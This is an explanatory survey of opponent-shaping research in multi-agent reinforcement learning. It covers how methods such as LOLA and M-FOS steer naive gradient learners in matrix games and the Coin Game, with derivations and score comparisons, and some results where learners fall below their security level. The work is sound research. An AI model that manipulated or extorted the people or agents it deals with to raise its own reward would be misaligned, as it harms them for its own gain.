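# How opponent-shaping agents exploit naive gradient learners

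## The games, the naive learner and the shaping agent

Opponent shaping is a topic in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward while other programs also learn. In most such systems, every agent is a naive learner. It adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, in small steps to increase its own reward, and it treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. A shaper takes the other agent's learning into account and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what that agent learns to do. The other agent is called an "opponent" by convention, even though both players can gain by cooperating in most of the games.

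Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, with a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates one learning step of the other agent and adjusts its own policy to steer that step in its favour. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), explains that to a standard learning agent, another learner is no different from a tree.

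The effect is easiest to see in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player -1 per round, and mutual defection gives each -2. Foerster and colleagues found that two naive learners end at about -1.98 each, close to constant mutual defection. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) replaced one naive learner with a shaper, M-FOS. The shaper averaged -0.51, better than the score for mutual cooperation, while the naive learner averaged -2.14, worse than the -2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

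Other groups have found the same thing. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rerun of M-FOS in which the shaper got -0.476 and the learner got -2.174, with a second run within a few thousandths of the first. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) measures an even wider gap in a version of the game with a finite number of rounds, where the shaper got -0.1 and the learner got -2.8, compared with -2.0 each for two naive learners. However, some shapers leave both players better off than two naive learners would be, and the main open question about the method is what determines which outcome occurs.

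### Four games

Most of the evidence comes from three matrix games and one grid world. In each matrix game, both players simultaneously choose one of two actions, and the two choices together determine both payoffs. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both play the first | Row first, column second | Row second, column first | Both play the second |
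|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | -1, -1 | -3, 0 | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |
| Matching pennies (heads / tails) | +1, -1 | -1, +1 | -1, +1 | +1, -1 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 0, 0 | -1, +1 | +1, -1 | -100, -100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a payoff exactly 1 higher than cooperating in any given round, whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone) when the game is played once. When the game is repeated without a fixed end, it has infinitely many equilibria, some of them cooperative, because a player can make its future behaviour depend on what the other has done.

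The payoffs above are the usual ones in this literature, but Lee and colleagues' experiments give 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The steps between neighbouring payoffs are 2, 2 and 1, compared with 1, 1 and 1 in the table. No rescaling or shift turns one set of payoffs into the other, so scores from the two games can't be compared directly.

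Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which the row player wins when the coins match and the column player wins when they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time and earn 0 on average. The game is a clean test of exploitation because the players can't gain by cooperating, so anything a shaper earns above 0 is an equal loss for the learner.

Chicken models two drivers heading for each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. If one driver is certain to go straight, the other does best to swerve and lose 1. Whoever commits first therefore has a great advantage, but if both commit, they crash. Lee and colleagues use a gentler version in which a crash scores 0 and swerving scores 1, so a driver loses much less by refusing to swerve.

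Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game spreads the same dilemma over many moves. A red player and a blue player move around a small grid (three by three in Lu and colleagues' experiments) where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Taking a coin of one's own colour therefore raises the joint score by 1, while taking one of the other's lowers it by 1. Two greedy players who pick up every coin in reach average zero, because half the coins each one takes are the other's colour and the penalties cancel the gains.

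Cooperation in this game means leaving certain coins alone. It is not a single action, and a learner has to work out how to reach a coin before it can work out which coins to leave.

The rules of the Coin Game vary between papers. Foerster and colleagues put one coin on the grid at a time and draw the colour of the next one at random. In Khan and colleagues' version, a collected coin reappears elsewhere in the same colour, the edges of the grid wrap around, and two players who reach a coin together both collect it. Lee and colleagues use these rules with one coin of each colour on the board, and when players tie, both get +1 while the coin's owner still loses 2. Some authors report points per step and others points per episode, so it is safer to compare a shaper's score with its partner's, or with the scores of two naive learners under the same rules, than with a score from another paper.

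### Policies, returns and the naive update

In the matrix games, most experiments give the players memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action first). Foerster and colleagues justify this restriction by citing Press and Dyson's proof that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the other player into a memory-one game.

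The best-known policy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so its five probabilities are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever and earn -1 each, and neither can gain by switching to constant defection if future rounds are weighted heavily enough. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat when they trained against each other. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that this surprised the researchers, whose ordinary agents had kept defecting.

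To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stretch of play. The usual choice is the discounted return, scaled to read as a payoff per round:

V = (1 - γ) · (r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + ...)

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the payoffs in successive rounds, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rounds count less. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.9 in matching pennies.

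When both players use memory-one policies, one can calculate V without simulating the game. The probabilities of each round's outcomes depend only on the previous outcome, so play is a Markov chain with four states. Let v₀ be the row vector of first-round outcome probabilities, M the 4×4 matrix of transition probabilities between outcomes, and u the column vector of a player's payoffs. Then V = (1 - γ) · v₀ (I - γM)⁻¹ u, where I is the identity matrix. Each entry of M is a product of one probability from each policy, so V is a smooth function of both policies and its derivatives can be calculated exactly.

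The naive learner needs only one of those derivatives. Call its parameters θ and the other player's φ. After the k-th stretch of play it makes the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α · ∇θ V(θₖ, φₖ)

The learner's new parameters equal its old parameters plus a step size α times the gradient of its own return. The gradient is taken with respect to θ alone, with φₖ held constant. The learner responds to the other player's current policy, and quickly if α is large. It is naive only in that its update doesn't account for the possibility that φ may be different next time or may depend on θ.

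The parameters are usually five unbounded numbers, each of which the logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts to a probability between 0 and 1. The slope of that function at probability q is q(1 - q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5 and about 0.01 when q is 0.01. A learner that has become nearly certain to defect therefore changes its parameters about 25 times more slowly than an undecided one facing the same incentive.

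Lu and colleagues' learner takes steps of size 1 on the plain discounted sum, without the factor 1 - γ. Lee and colleagues point out that with γ at 0.96, this amounts to a step size of 25 on the per-round scale. Much of what happens to the learner may depend on how fast it learns.

When the gradient can't be computed exactly, as in the Coin Game, the learner estimates it from sampled play. Most of the experiments do this with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far a single update can move a policy. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same method to a language model. The model's prompt contains the rules of the game and the last pair of moves, and PPO adjusts its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. This learner is naive in the same sense as the five-parameter learner.

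### Shaping as a game over learning

A shaper's problem has a longer horizon. Lu and colleagues describe it as a meta-game played on top of the original game. Each move in the meta-game is a whole episode of the original game.

1. A learner with a random starting policy enters the game.
2. The shaper and the learner play one inner episode with their current policies, and the shaper collects its return from it.
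3. The learner makes its naive update.
4. The shaper chooses its policy for the next inner episode, and play goes back to step 2.

After a set number of inner episodes the meta-episode ends. The shaper's score is the sum over all of them,

J = V_S(φ₀, θ₀) + V_S(φ₁, θ₁) + ... + V_S(φ_T, θ_T)

where V_S is the shaper's return in one inner episode. An optimiser then changes the shaper so as to raise J, a fresh learner enters, and the procedure starts again.

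The learner's update increases its return in the episode just played, but the shaper's score J also depends on θ₁, θ₂ and all later θ, which are affected by what the shaper did earlier. The shaper can therefore score higher by giving up reward in the first few episodes if this moves the learner to a policy that gives the shaper more reward over the remaining ninety. Such a plan doesn't have to be programmed in, because an optimiser that raises J will find one if it exists.

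Lu and colleagues let the learner update 100 times per meta-episode in the matrix games. In their Coin Game, a meta-episode has 16 inner episodes of 16 steps each. Khan and colleagues call a meta-episode a "trial", and Lee and colleagues call it a "lifetime".

Papers also differ in what the shaper may change between learner updates. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) holds the shaper's five probabilities fixed while the learner takes 50 gradient steps, and changes them only afterwards. Khan and colleagues also freeze the shaper's parameters, but their shaper is a network whose memory persists across inner episodes, so its behaviour can change as the learner changes. M-FOS outputs an entirely new policy each time the learner updates. This difference matters because a policy that never changes can keep a learner at a particular policy only if staying there is in the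 learner's own interest.

The two players also have very unequal experience. The learner starts from random parameters and meets one partner. In Lee and colleagues' rerun of M-FOS on the matrix games, the shaper trained for 1,024 updates on 4,096 meta-episodes each, or about 4.2 million learners, all following the same rule. In these games, M-FOS also receives the learner's exact policy after each episode. This is a generous assumption, but shaping doesn't require it, since Khan and colleagues' shaper gets its results from its own observations of play.

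### A small model of the learner's incentive

A model much simpler than any of the experiments illustrates how a shaper can get a self-interested learner to cooperate, though it leaves out most of what makes real shapers interesting.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, a player's payoff in any round is

-2, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself.

All four entries match, so the game is a form of what biologists call the donation game, in which a player can give up some payoff (here 1) to add to the other's (here 2). LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) note in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that payoffs in such games, over many rounds, depend only on how often each player cooperates, not on when. Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 lack this property.

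Now let the learner cooperate with the same probability q in every round. The shaper cooperates with probability r after the learner has cooperated and with probability d after the learner has defected. Over a long game without discounting, the shaper then cooperates in a fraction d + (r - d)q of the rounds, and the learner's average payoff is

-2 + 2[d + (r - d)q] - q = -2 + 2d + [2(r - d) - 1]q

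The slope in q is 2(r - d) - 1, so the learner's gradient points towards cooperation only when r - d exceeds one half. The direction depends on how much the shaper's cooperation varies with the learner's behaviour, not on how much the shaper cooperates overall.

The shaper's own payoff is -2 - d + [2 - (r - d)]q. Its slope in q is at least 1, so the shaper always gains when the learner cooperates more. The table shows where a patient naive learner ends up against four fixed policies.

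| Shaper's policy | r | d | Slope for the learner | Learner ends at | Learner earns | Shaper earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | -1 | q = 0 | -2 | -2 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | -1 | q = 0 | 0 | -3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | +1 | q = 1 | -1 | -1 |
| Return 60% of cooperation, never forgive | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | q = 1 | -1.8 | -0.6 |

The learner learns to defect against unconditional cooperation just as surely as against unconditional defection. The last row is a mild extortion policy. Cooperating is still the learner's best reply, but the shaper gains 1.4 over mutual defection while the learner gains 0.2.

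The model may also explain why two naive learners end near -2. Their policies start out random, so each player's probability of cooperating after the other cooperates is rarely more than one half higher than after the other defects. Each learner therefore usually gains by cooperating less, and both move toward defection.

In *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, LaPorte and Nowak (2023) find the same threshold for populations that evolve along the payoff gradient, with strategies that respond only to the co-player's last move. Cooperation rises where the difference between the two response probabilities, which they call r, is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, and falls elsewhere. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the ratio is one half. Everyone in their model evolves and there is no shaping agent, so their result matches on the learner's incentive but doesn't show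 whether a shaper would succeed.

Discounting raises the threshold. The shaper responds one round after the learner's move, so its response counts for γ times as much, and the slope becomes 2γ(r - d) - 1. At γ = 0.96, r - d must exceed about 0.52 instead of 0.5. Below γ = 0.5, even tit-for-tat fails to make cooperation worthwhile.

Because the payoffs are additive, the two players' published average payoffs give two equations that can be solved for their cooperation rates. Lu and colleagues' figures of -0.51 for the shaper and -2.14 for the learner imply that the learner cooperated about 95% of the time and the shaper about 40%. Khan and colleagues' corresponding figures of -0.1 and -2.8 imply that the learner cooperated almost always and the shaper about 10% of the time. Lee and colleagues measured these rates directly for their own new shaper, in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, with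 similar results. By the end of 50 inner episodes, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%.

These rates do not fit a fixed policy in the small model. If a shaper cooperates 40% of the time with a learner that cooperates 95% of the time, the difference r - d can be at most about 0.43, even if the shaper never cooperates after the learner defects. Because that is below one half, the learner's gradient would push it back towards defection. M-FOS had to keep changing its policy between updates to hold the learner at 95%.

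## How a lopsided outcome is measured

M-FOS cooperated less than half as often as the learner it played against. That outcome is plainly lopsided, but whether the learner ended up worse off depends on what its payoff is compared with. One option is the baseline outcome, what two naive learners earn when they train together in the same game. Another is the learner's security level, the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does.

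In the prisoner's dilemma the security level is -2, which a player can guarantee by always defecting. A player can't guarantee more, because the other may always defect too. In matching pennies the level is 0, because either player can fix both averages at 0 by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. In chicken the level is -1. A driver who always swerves never loses more than that, and no driver can guarantee more, because the other may always go straight. Repeating the game doesn't change these levels, because both players can make the same choices in every round.

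The two comparisons give nearly the same result in the prisoner's dilemma and in matching pennies, where two naive learners end up close to their security levels. They differ in chicken, where two naive learners averaged 0 in experiments by Lu and colleagues, one point above the security level.

### Three outcomes under one word

Papers on shaping use "exploit" for three different results. In the mildest, both agents do better than the baseline, but the shaper gains more than the learner. In a test by Foerster and colleagues, LOLA earned -1.28 and its naive partner earned -1.54, while two naive learners playing each other each earned -1.99. Foerster and colleagues still describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner".

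A harsher result leaves the learner at about its security level while the shaper gains. The clearest case is chicken, where M-FOS averaged 0.97 and the learner -1.03. The learner ended up swerving while M-FOS drove straight, and swerving is the best reply to a driver who goes straight. Swerving loses 1 point, and the learner's extra loss of 0.03 comes from crashes. The two players' scores sum to -200 in a crash and to zero in every other outcome, so a joint average of -0.06 means that they crashed in about 3 rounds out of 10,000.

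In the worst case, the learner scores below its security level, so it would have done better to ignore its partner and repeat the safe choice. M-FOS's partner, for example, scores -2.14 in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, every lopsided result leaves the learner below its security level.

Khan and colleagues describe all three shapers they tested in the prisoner's dilemma as reaching "extortion-like" policies, although their opponents, the learners, scored -2.8, -2.3 and -1.3. The last learner, which faced the Good Shepherd method, scored 0.7 above the baseline of -2.0.

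"Extortion" has a narrower meaning in game theory. Press and Dyson showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012) that one player can enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, write the relation as

s_X - P = χ (s_Y - P), with χ > 1

where P is the payoff for mutual defection, s_X is the extortioner's average payoff and s_Y is the other player's. The extortioner's surplus over mutual defection is always χ times the other player's surplus. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* includes policies that leave the other player a half, a third or a quarter of the extortioner's surplus. With a half, on the main payoff scale (0, -1, -2 and -3), a partner that always cooperates earns -1.4 and the extortioner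 earns -0.8.

Extortion in this sense can't push the learner below -2. The formula gives both surpluses the same sign, so if the learner fell below -2, the extortioner would too, and their joint score would be below -4. No round has a joint payoff that low. Chen and Fu show that this protection can fail in games where a defector and a cooperator together earn less than two defectors do, and that an extortioner in such games can even end up behind its partner. The prisoner's dilemmas in the shaping experiments aren't of that type.

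By the strict definition, "extortion" fits the mild Good Shepherd result better than the learner's -2.8 against Khan and colleagues' own shaper. Lu and colleagues point out that their learner's -2.14 is lower than extortion could make it. Their claim that M-FOS discovered extortion rests partly on a separate test against a partner that always plays its best reply. In that test, the two players' payoffs fell close to a straight line. *AI Finds A Way* repeats the claim for M-FOS agents in general.

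One pair of scores can't establish extortion. LOLA's surplus of 0.72 is about 1.6 times the learner's 0.46, but a line can be drawn through (-2, -2) and any other point. To show extortion, the ratio has to hold against many different partner policies. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) notes that the algebraic definition is rigid and requires complete knowledge of a policy's probabilities, and proposes a way to detect extortion from play.

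Even an unequal gain can arguably be called exploitation. Both players could have had -1, and the shaper gets the larger share by taking advantage of the learner's failure to recognize that it is being shaped. Press and Dyson describe the extortioner's portion as "an unfair share of rewards", and people often react to it as unfair. Chen and Fu cite experiments in which human players refused to give in to extortion because they cared about fairness, and the extortioners lost more from the refusal than the players did.

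The argument against calling a score of -1.54 exploitation is that the learner does better with the shaper than with another learner like itself. It also earns more than its security level of -2, the score it can guarantee by defecting in every round. A learner scoring -2.8 could gain at least 0.8 by defecting in every round. Using "exploitation" for both outcomes obscures whether the learner would be better off without the shaper's influence, which seems more important than who earned more. The term is therefore clearest when it refers to scores below the security level.

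### What the shaper's score implies about the learner

Some experiments report only one player's return. Balaguer and colleagues plot the shaper's return over 50 learner steps but omit the learner's return. In the prisoner's dilemma, readers can sometimes infer from the shaper's score alone that the learner's score has fallen below -2.

With the shaper's payoff first, the four outcomes are (-1, -1), (0, -3), (-3, 0) and (-2, -2). Twice the shaper's payoff plus the learner's comes to -3 in the first two and -6 in the other two. Since any average score is a weighted average of these outcomes, it must satisfy

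2 V_S + V_L ≤ -3

where V_S is the shaper's score and V_L the learner's. If the learner earns at least -2, the shaper can earn at most -0.5. That ceiling lies halfway between (0, -3) and (-1, -1), where the learner always cooperates and the shaper cooperates half the time. A shaper that scores above -0.5 must have a partner below its security level.

A shaper can score below the ceiling even when the learner does very badly, because rounds in which the learner defects lower the shaper's score. M-FOS, for example, averaged -0.51, just under the ceiling, while the learner still scored below -2. Where a paper gives the learner's score, it is better to use that directly.

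For other versions of the prisoner's dilemma, let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The ceiling is R + (T - R)(R - P)/(R - S). It is 0 in matching pennies and 1 in chicken. Since 1 is the highest payoff in chicken, the shaper's score alone can never show that the learner fell below -1.

### Converting between payoff tables

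If two payoff tables differ only by a constant, subtracting that constant from one set of scores makes the two sets comparable. Balaguer and colleagues, for example, subtracted 4 from the payoffs of twelve standard games so that they run from -3 to 0, which puts their prisoner's dilemma on the main scale.

In the chicken game in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and -5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the usual game, except that a crash is -7 instead of -100. The language-model shaper's 2.98 and its partner's 1.01 become 0.98 and -0.99, almost the same as the M-FOS result. Crashes were rare in both experiments, so the different penalties hardly affect this comparison, although a smaller penalty gives a learner less reason to swerve.

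The prisoner's dilemma in the same paper has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. No shift or rescaling turns these into the main scale, because the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection is twice as large as each of the other two gaps. These payoffs are still additive, since a player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if the player cooperates. Both cooperation rates can therefore be calculated from the scores, as before, and used to convert the result to the main scale. The shaper's 3.96 and the learner's 0.10 imply that the learner cooperated in more than 99% of rounds and the shaper in about 3%. On the main scale, the same play would earn the shaper about -0.04 and the learner about -2.93, which is slightly more lopsided than Khan and colleagues' -0.1 and -2.8.

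A converted score shows what the same moves would have earned under other payoffs, but a learner might have learned different moves under those payoffs. With benefits of 3 instead of the main scale's 2, a shaper can make cooperation worthwhile for the learner by cooperating just over 33 percentage points more often after the learner cooperates than after it defects. On the main scale, the gap must exceed 50 percentage points.

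This method doesn't work for Lee and colleagues' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which aren't additive. With these payoffs, one can at best place a score between fixed points of the same game.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Security level | Mutual cooperation | Shaper's ceiling if the learner gets its security level | Highest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, -1, -2, -3 | -2 | -1 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 3.67 | 4 |
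| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 5 |

If a shaper scores 3.96 in the second game, the learner must have fallen below its security level, but the same score in the third game would not prove this.

### What the experiments score

The same method can get very different scores even when the payoffs are identical. In matching pennies, M-FOS scored 0.20 per round in Lu and colleagues' experiments and 0.8 in Khan and colleagues'. A score of v in this game means winning a fraction (1 + v)/2 of the rounds, so M-FOS won 60% of rounds in the first case and 90% in the second. The two groups used different learners and measured scores over different periods, and it isn't clear how much each difference contributed.

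| Experiment | Period scored | Values | Learner | Repetitions | Baseline of two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues, matrix games | End of training | Exact | Trains together with LOLA | 50 for two agents of the same kind; no number for LOLA against a naive learner | Yes |
| Balaguer and colleagues, matrix games | Each of 50 learner steps | Exact | Fresh, against a fixed shaper | 5 | No; fixed strategies and LOLA instead |
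| Lu and colleagues, matrix games | Average over 100 learner updates | Exact | Fresh | 10 | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues, matrix games | After convergence, in trials of 100 episodes | Sampled play | Fresh, against a shaper with frozen parameters | 20 learners | Yes |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | 100 games after training | Sampled play | Trained alongside the shaper, then frozen | 5; 10 for the chicken baseline | Yes |

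An average over all of learning can hide a change partway through. Suppose both players cooperate for 50 inner episodes, then the shaper defects for 50 more while the learner keeps cooperating. The shaper averages -0.5 and the learner -2. The learner therefore appears to be at its security level, although it spent half the episodes one point below it. But the average does count whatever the shaper gave up early on, which a score taken after convergence leaves out. Balaguer and colleagues favour scoring the whole learning trajectory because real institutions deal with people who keep adapting.

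Exact values remove sampling noise, but they also give the learner a perfect gradient, which it wouldn't have in most applications. Discounting also makes early rounds count more. With γ at 0.96, the first 20 rounds carry 56% of the weight in an infinitely long game. Sampled play is closer to what a real learner faces, but the language models sometimes answered with something other than a legal move. The evaluation drops those rounds, which involved about 2% of actions in the prisoner's dilemma.

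The number of repetitions can also be misleading. Khan and colleagues repeated the matrix games with 20 different learners, so the standard deviation of 0.02 in the shaper's score measures variation among learners. Retraining the shaper from scratch might change its score by more. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. In the prisoner's dilemma, PPO gave the shaper -0.51 and the learner -2.14, which is below the learner's security level. A genetic algorithm gave the shaper -0.745 and the learner -1.69, which is above the baseline. The choice of optimiser therefore changed the kind of outcome as well as its size.

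A baseline average can hide unequal outcomes. When two language-model learners played chicken, every run ended with one player going straight and earning 3 while the other swerved and earned 1. Each learner averaged 2.00 across runs, so the 1.01 earned by the shaper's partner looks like a loss of about 1. But the outcome was already unequal without the shaper, which made sure that it was the one to benefit. To separate shaping from experience, Khan and colleagues add a second baseline in their grid worlds, in which they freeze one agent from a fully trained naive pair and train a new learner against it.

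The most serious gap is that many scores don't show whether the learner would recover if it kept learning. The language-model evaluation freezes both players, so it can only show that the learner was cooperating with a near-constant defector when training stopped. A shaper that cooperates in 3% of rounds can't give the learner the one-third difference in response that makes cooperation worthwhile, so under the simple model the learner had an incentive to defect. Games of 50 and 100 rounds gave nearly the same scores as games of 20, but the learner didn't update during those games either.

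Recovery could still be slow. During training, each of the learner's updates used 100 rounds of play. A learner that defects in less than 1% of rounds would defect less than once per update on average, so it would have little chance to learn that defecting earns a higher reward.

The length of the test can also change which strategy earns more against human partners. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer players and found that extortion earned more than a generous policy when play lasted long enough and the people knew they were playing a computer.

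Khan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on recovery, having let learners in the Coin Game continue for 5,000 episodes. The learner facing the team's own shaper fell from -3.35 to -4.84 per episode. The learner facing the Good Shepherd improved from -4.17 to -3.31, still far below the roughly 0.3 to 0.4 that two naive learners earned. However, a skilled partner in the Coin Game can take the coins before a beginner reaches them, which may prevent the beginner from learning. This long test covered only grid worlds. In the matrix version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner scored -2.8, the trials ended after 100 episodes.

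## LOLA and learned starting policies: both players gain, the shaper often more

LOLA, the oldest shaping method, is milder than the shaper that pushed its partner down to -2.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner does better against LOLA than against another naive learner. LOLA optimizes only its own return, so the learner's gain is a by-product of the update rule.

### One anticipated learning step

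Let φ be the shaper's parameters and θ the learner's, with V_S and V_L as their returns. A naive agent in the shaper's position would follow the gradient of V_S(φ, θ). LOLA instead tries to increase the return it would get after the learner has made one more naive step:

V_S(φ, θ + Δθ), where Δθ = η · ∇θ V_L(φ, θ)

The number η is the look-ahead rate, the step size that LOLA assumes the learner uses. The shaper's policy affects the learner's gradient, so Δθ depends on φ, and LOLA can differentiate through it. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

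V_S(φ, θ + Δθ) ≈ V_S(φ, θ) + (Δθ)ᵀ ∇θ V_S(φ, θ)

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression with respect to φ and get the update

Δφ = δ · ∇φ V_S + δη · (∇φ∇θ V_L) ∇θ V_S

where δ is LOLA's own step size. The first term is the ordinary naive gradient. The second term does the shaping and has two factors. The vector ∇θ V_S measures how much the shaper would gain from each possible change in the learner's parameters. The matrix ∇φ∇θ V_L, the mixed second derivative of the learner's return, measures how a change in the shaper's policy would alter the learner's next step. OpenAI explains the product with two agents called Alice and Bob: it measures how Alice can change Bob's learning step so that her own reward rises.

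The product rule also yields a third term, η(∇φ∇θ V_S)∇θ V_L. Foerster and colleagues drop it so that LOLA focuses on steering the learner's step. Some later versions keep it. Lu and colleagues, for example, differentiate the return after the learner's step without the expansion.

LOLA needs information about the learner to make this update, including the learner's parameters and the derivatives of its return. When LOLA doesn't have access to the parameters, it can fit a model of the learner's policy to the learner's observed moves. It can also estimate the derivatives from sampled play, but the second-derivative estimate is noisy, so Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 rollouts to reduce the noise.

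### The update in the small model

In the small model from the first section, the learner cooperates with probability q, and the shaper cooperates with probability r after the learner cooperates and d after it defects. The shaper's payoff is -2 - d + [2 - (r - d)]q, so its plain gradient is -q for r and -(1 - q) for d. Neither is ever positive, because cooperating lowers the shaper's payoff by 1 in the current round and the plain gradient leaves out any effect on what the learner does later.

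For the extra term, the shaper's gain from a rise in q is 2 - (r - d). The learner's slope in q is 2(r - d) - 1, which changes by +2 per unit of r and by -2 per unit of d. The extra term is therefore +2η[2 - (r - d)] for r and the same amount with a minus sign for d. If all three probabilities start at one half and η is 0.25, the numbers are:

| | Change in r | Change in d |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | -0.5 | -0.5 |
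| Extra term | +1.0 | -1.0 |
| LOLA update | +0.5 | -1.5 |

A naive agent lowers both probabilities, r and d, until it always defects. LOLA raises r and lowers d, which moves it towards tit-for-tat and widens the gap r - d that makes the learner cooperate.

The plain gradient keeps pulling r down, however, and it pulls hardest when the learner always cooperates. Where the two players settle depends on the look-ahead rate. If both adjust their probabilities directly in small steps, d falls to 0 and the model gives these end points:

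| Look-ahead rate η | Shaper's r | Learner's q | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | -1.55 | -2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | -0.875 | -2 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 1 | -0.75 | -1.5 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |

At low rates, the shaper returns just enough cooperation to keep the learner indifferent, and the learner gets only its security level. At high rates, the shaper plays tit-for-tat and the two split the gains equally. The shaper would earn the most at a rate of one third, where it gets -0.5 and the learner still gets -2. Above that rate, it returns more cooperation than it needs to, because it overestimates how much extra reciprocity will change the behavior of a learner that is already cooperating.

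These end points are not predictions for the experiments, where the players adjust logistic parameters instead of the probabilities themselves. The extra term then contains the factor [q(1 - q)]², because the learner's parameter enters both the shaper's gain and the learner's step. The factor is 0.0625 for an undecided learner and about 0.0001 for one that cooperates 1% of the time. LOLA's influence is therefore more than 600 times weaker on a learner that has nearly settled on defection than on an undecided one, so it matters a great deal whether shaping works early.

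### Scores against a naive learner

In Foerster and colleagues' matches with exact gradients, LOLA scored -1.28 and the naive learner scored -1.54. Two LOLA agents earned -1.04 each in the same experiments.

Lu and colleagues reran the match and got -1.30 for LOLA and -1.52 for the learner. The two results are closer than one might expect, given that their version of LOLA keeps the third term and they score a different period of learning. The table shows both results alongside those of the other shapers in this section, with M-FOS for contrast. The last column compares the learner's score with the baseline of two naive learners in the same experiments.

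| Shaper | Experiment | Shaper earns | Naive learner earns | Learner's gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | -1.28 | -1.54 | +0.45 |
| LOLA | Lu and colleagues | -1.30 | -1.52 | +0.46 |
| Second-order LOLA | Foerster and colleagues | -1.46 | -1.46 | +0.53 |
| M-MAML | Lu and colleagues | -1.25 | -1.28 | +0.70 |
| M-FOS | Lu and colleagues | -0.51 | -2.14 | -0.16 |

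The naive learner gains from meeting every shaper in the table except M-FOS. LOLA gets the larger share, but judging by the original scores, it cooperated in about 55% of rounds and the learner in about 63%. The corresponding figures for M-FOS and its partner were 40% and 95%. Lu and colleagues suspect that LOLA extracts less than M-FOS because it plans for only one learning step, while M-FOS is trained on its return over the whole meta-episode.

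LOLA also does better with a partner like itself (-1.04) than with a naive learner (-1.28), but M-FOS does better with a naive learner (-0.51) than with a copy of itself (-1.01). An agent that could choose its partners would therefore look for naive learners if it used M-FOS and avoid them if it used LOLA.

Foerster and colleagues also entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament against four older learning algorithms, including a naive Q-learner, which learns the value of each action instead of following a policy gradient. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma, but that average doesn't show what each of its partners earned.

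### Second-order LOLA and the arms race

LOLA can gain by anticipating a naive learner's update, so another agent might gain by anticipating LOLA's. Foerster and colleagues' second-order LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary LOLA agent and differentiates through that agent's update, which requires third derivatives.

The second-order agent did worse than ordinary LOLA against both ordinary LOLA and a naive learner. Against ordinary LOLA, it earned -1.17 and its partner -1.14, so both did worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other. Against a naive learner, both players earned -1.46. That was 0.18 less than ordinary LOLA earned against a naive learner, but 0.08 more than the learner earned against ordinary LOLA. A plausible reason is that ordinary LOLA models a naive learner correctly and the second-order agent does not.

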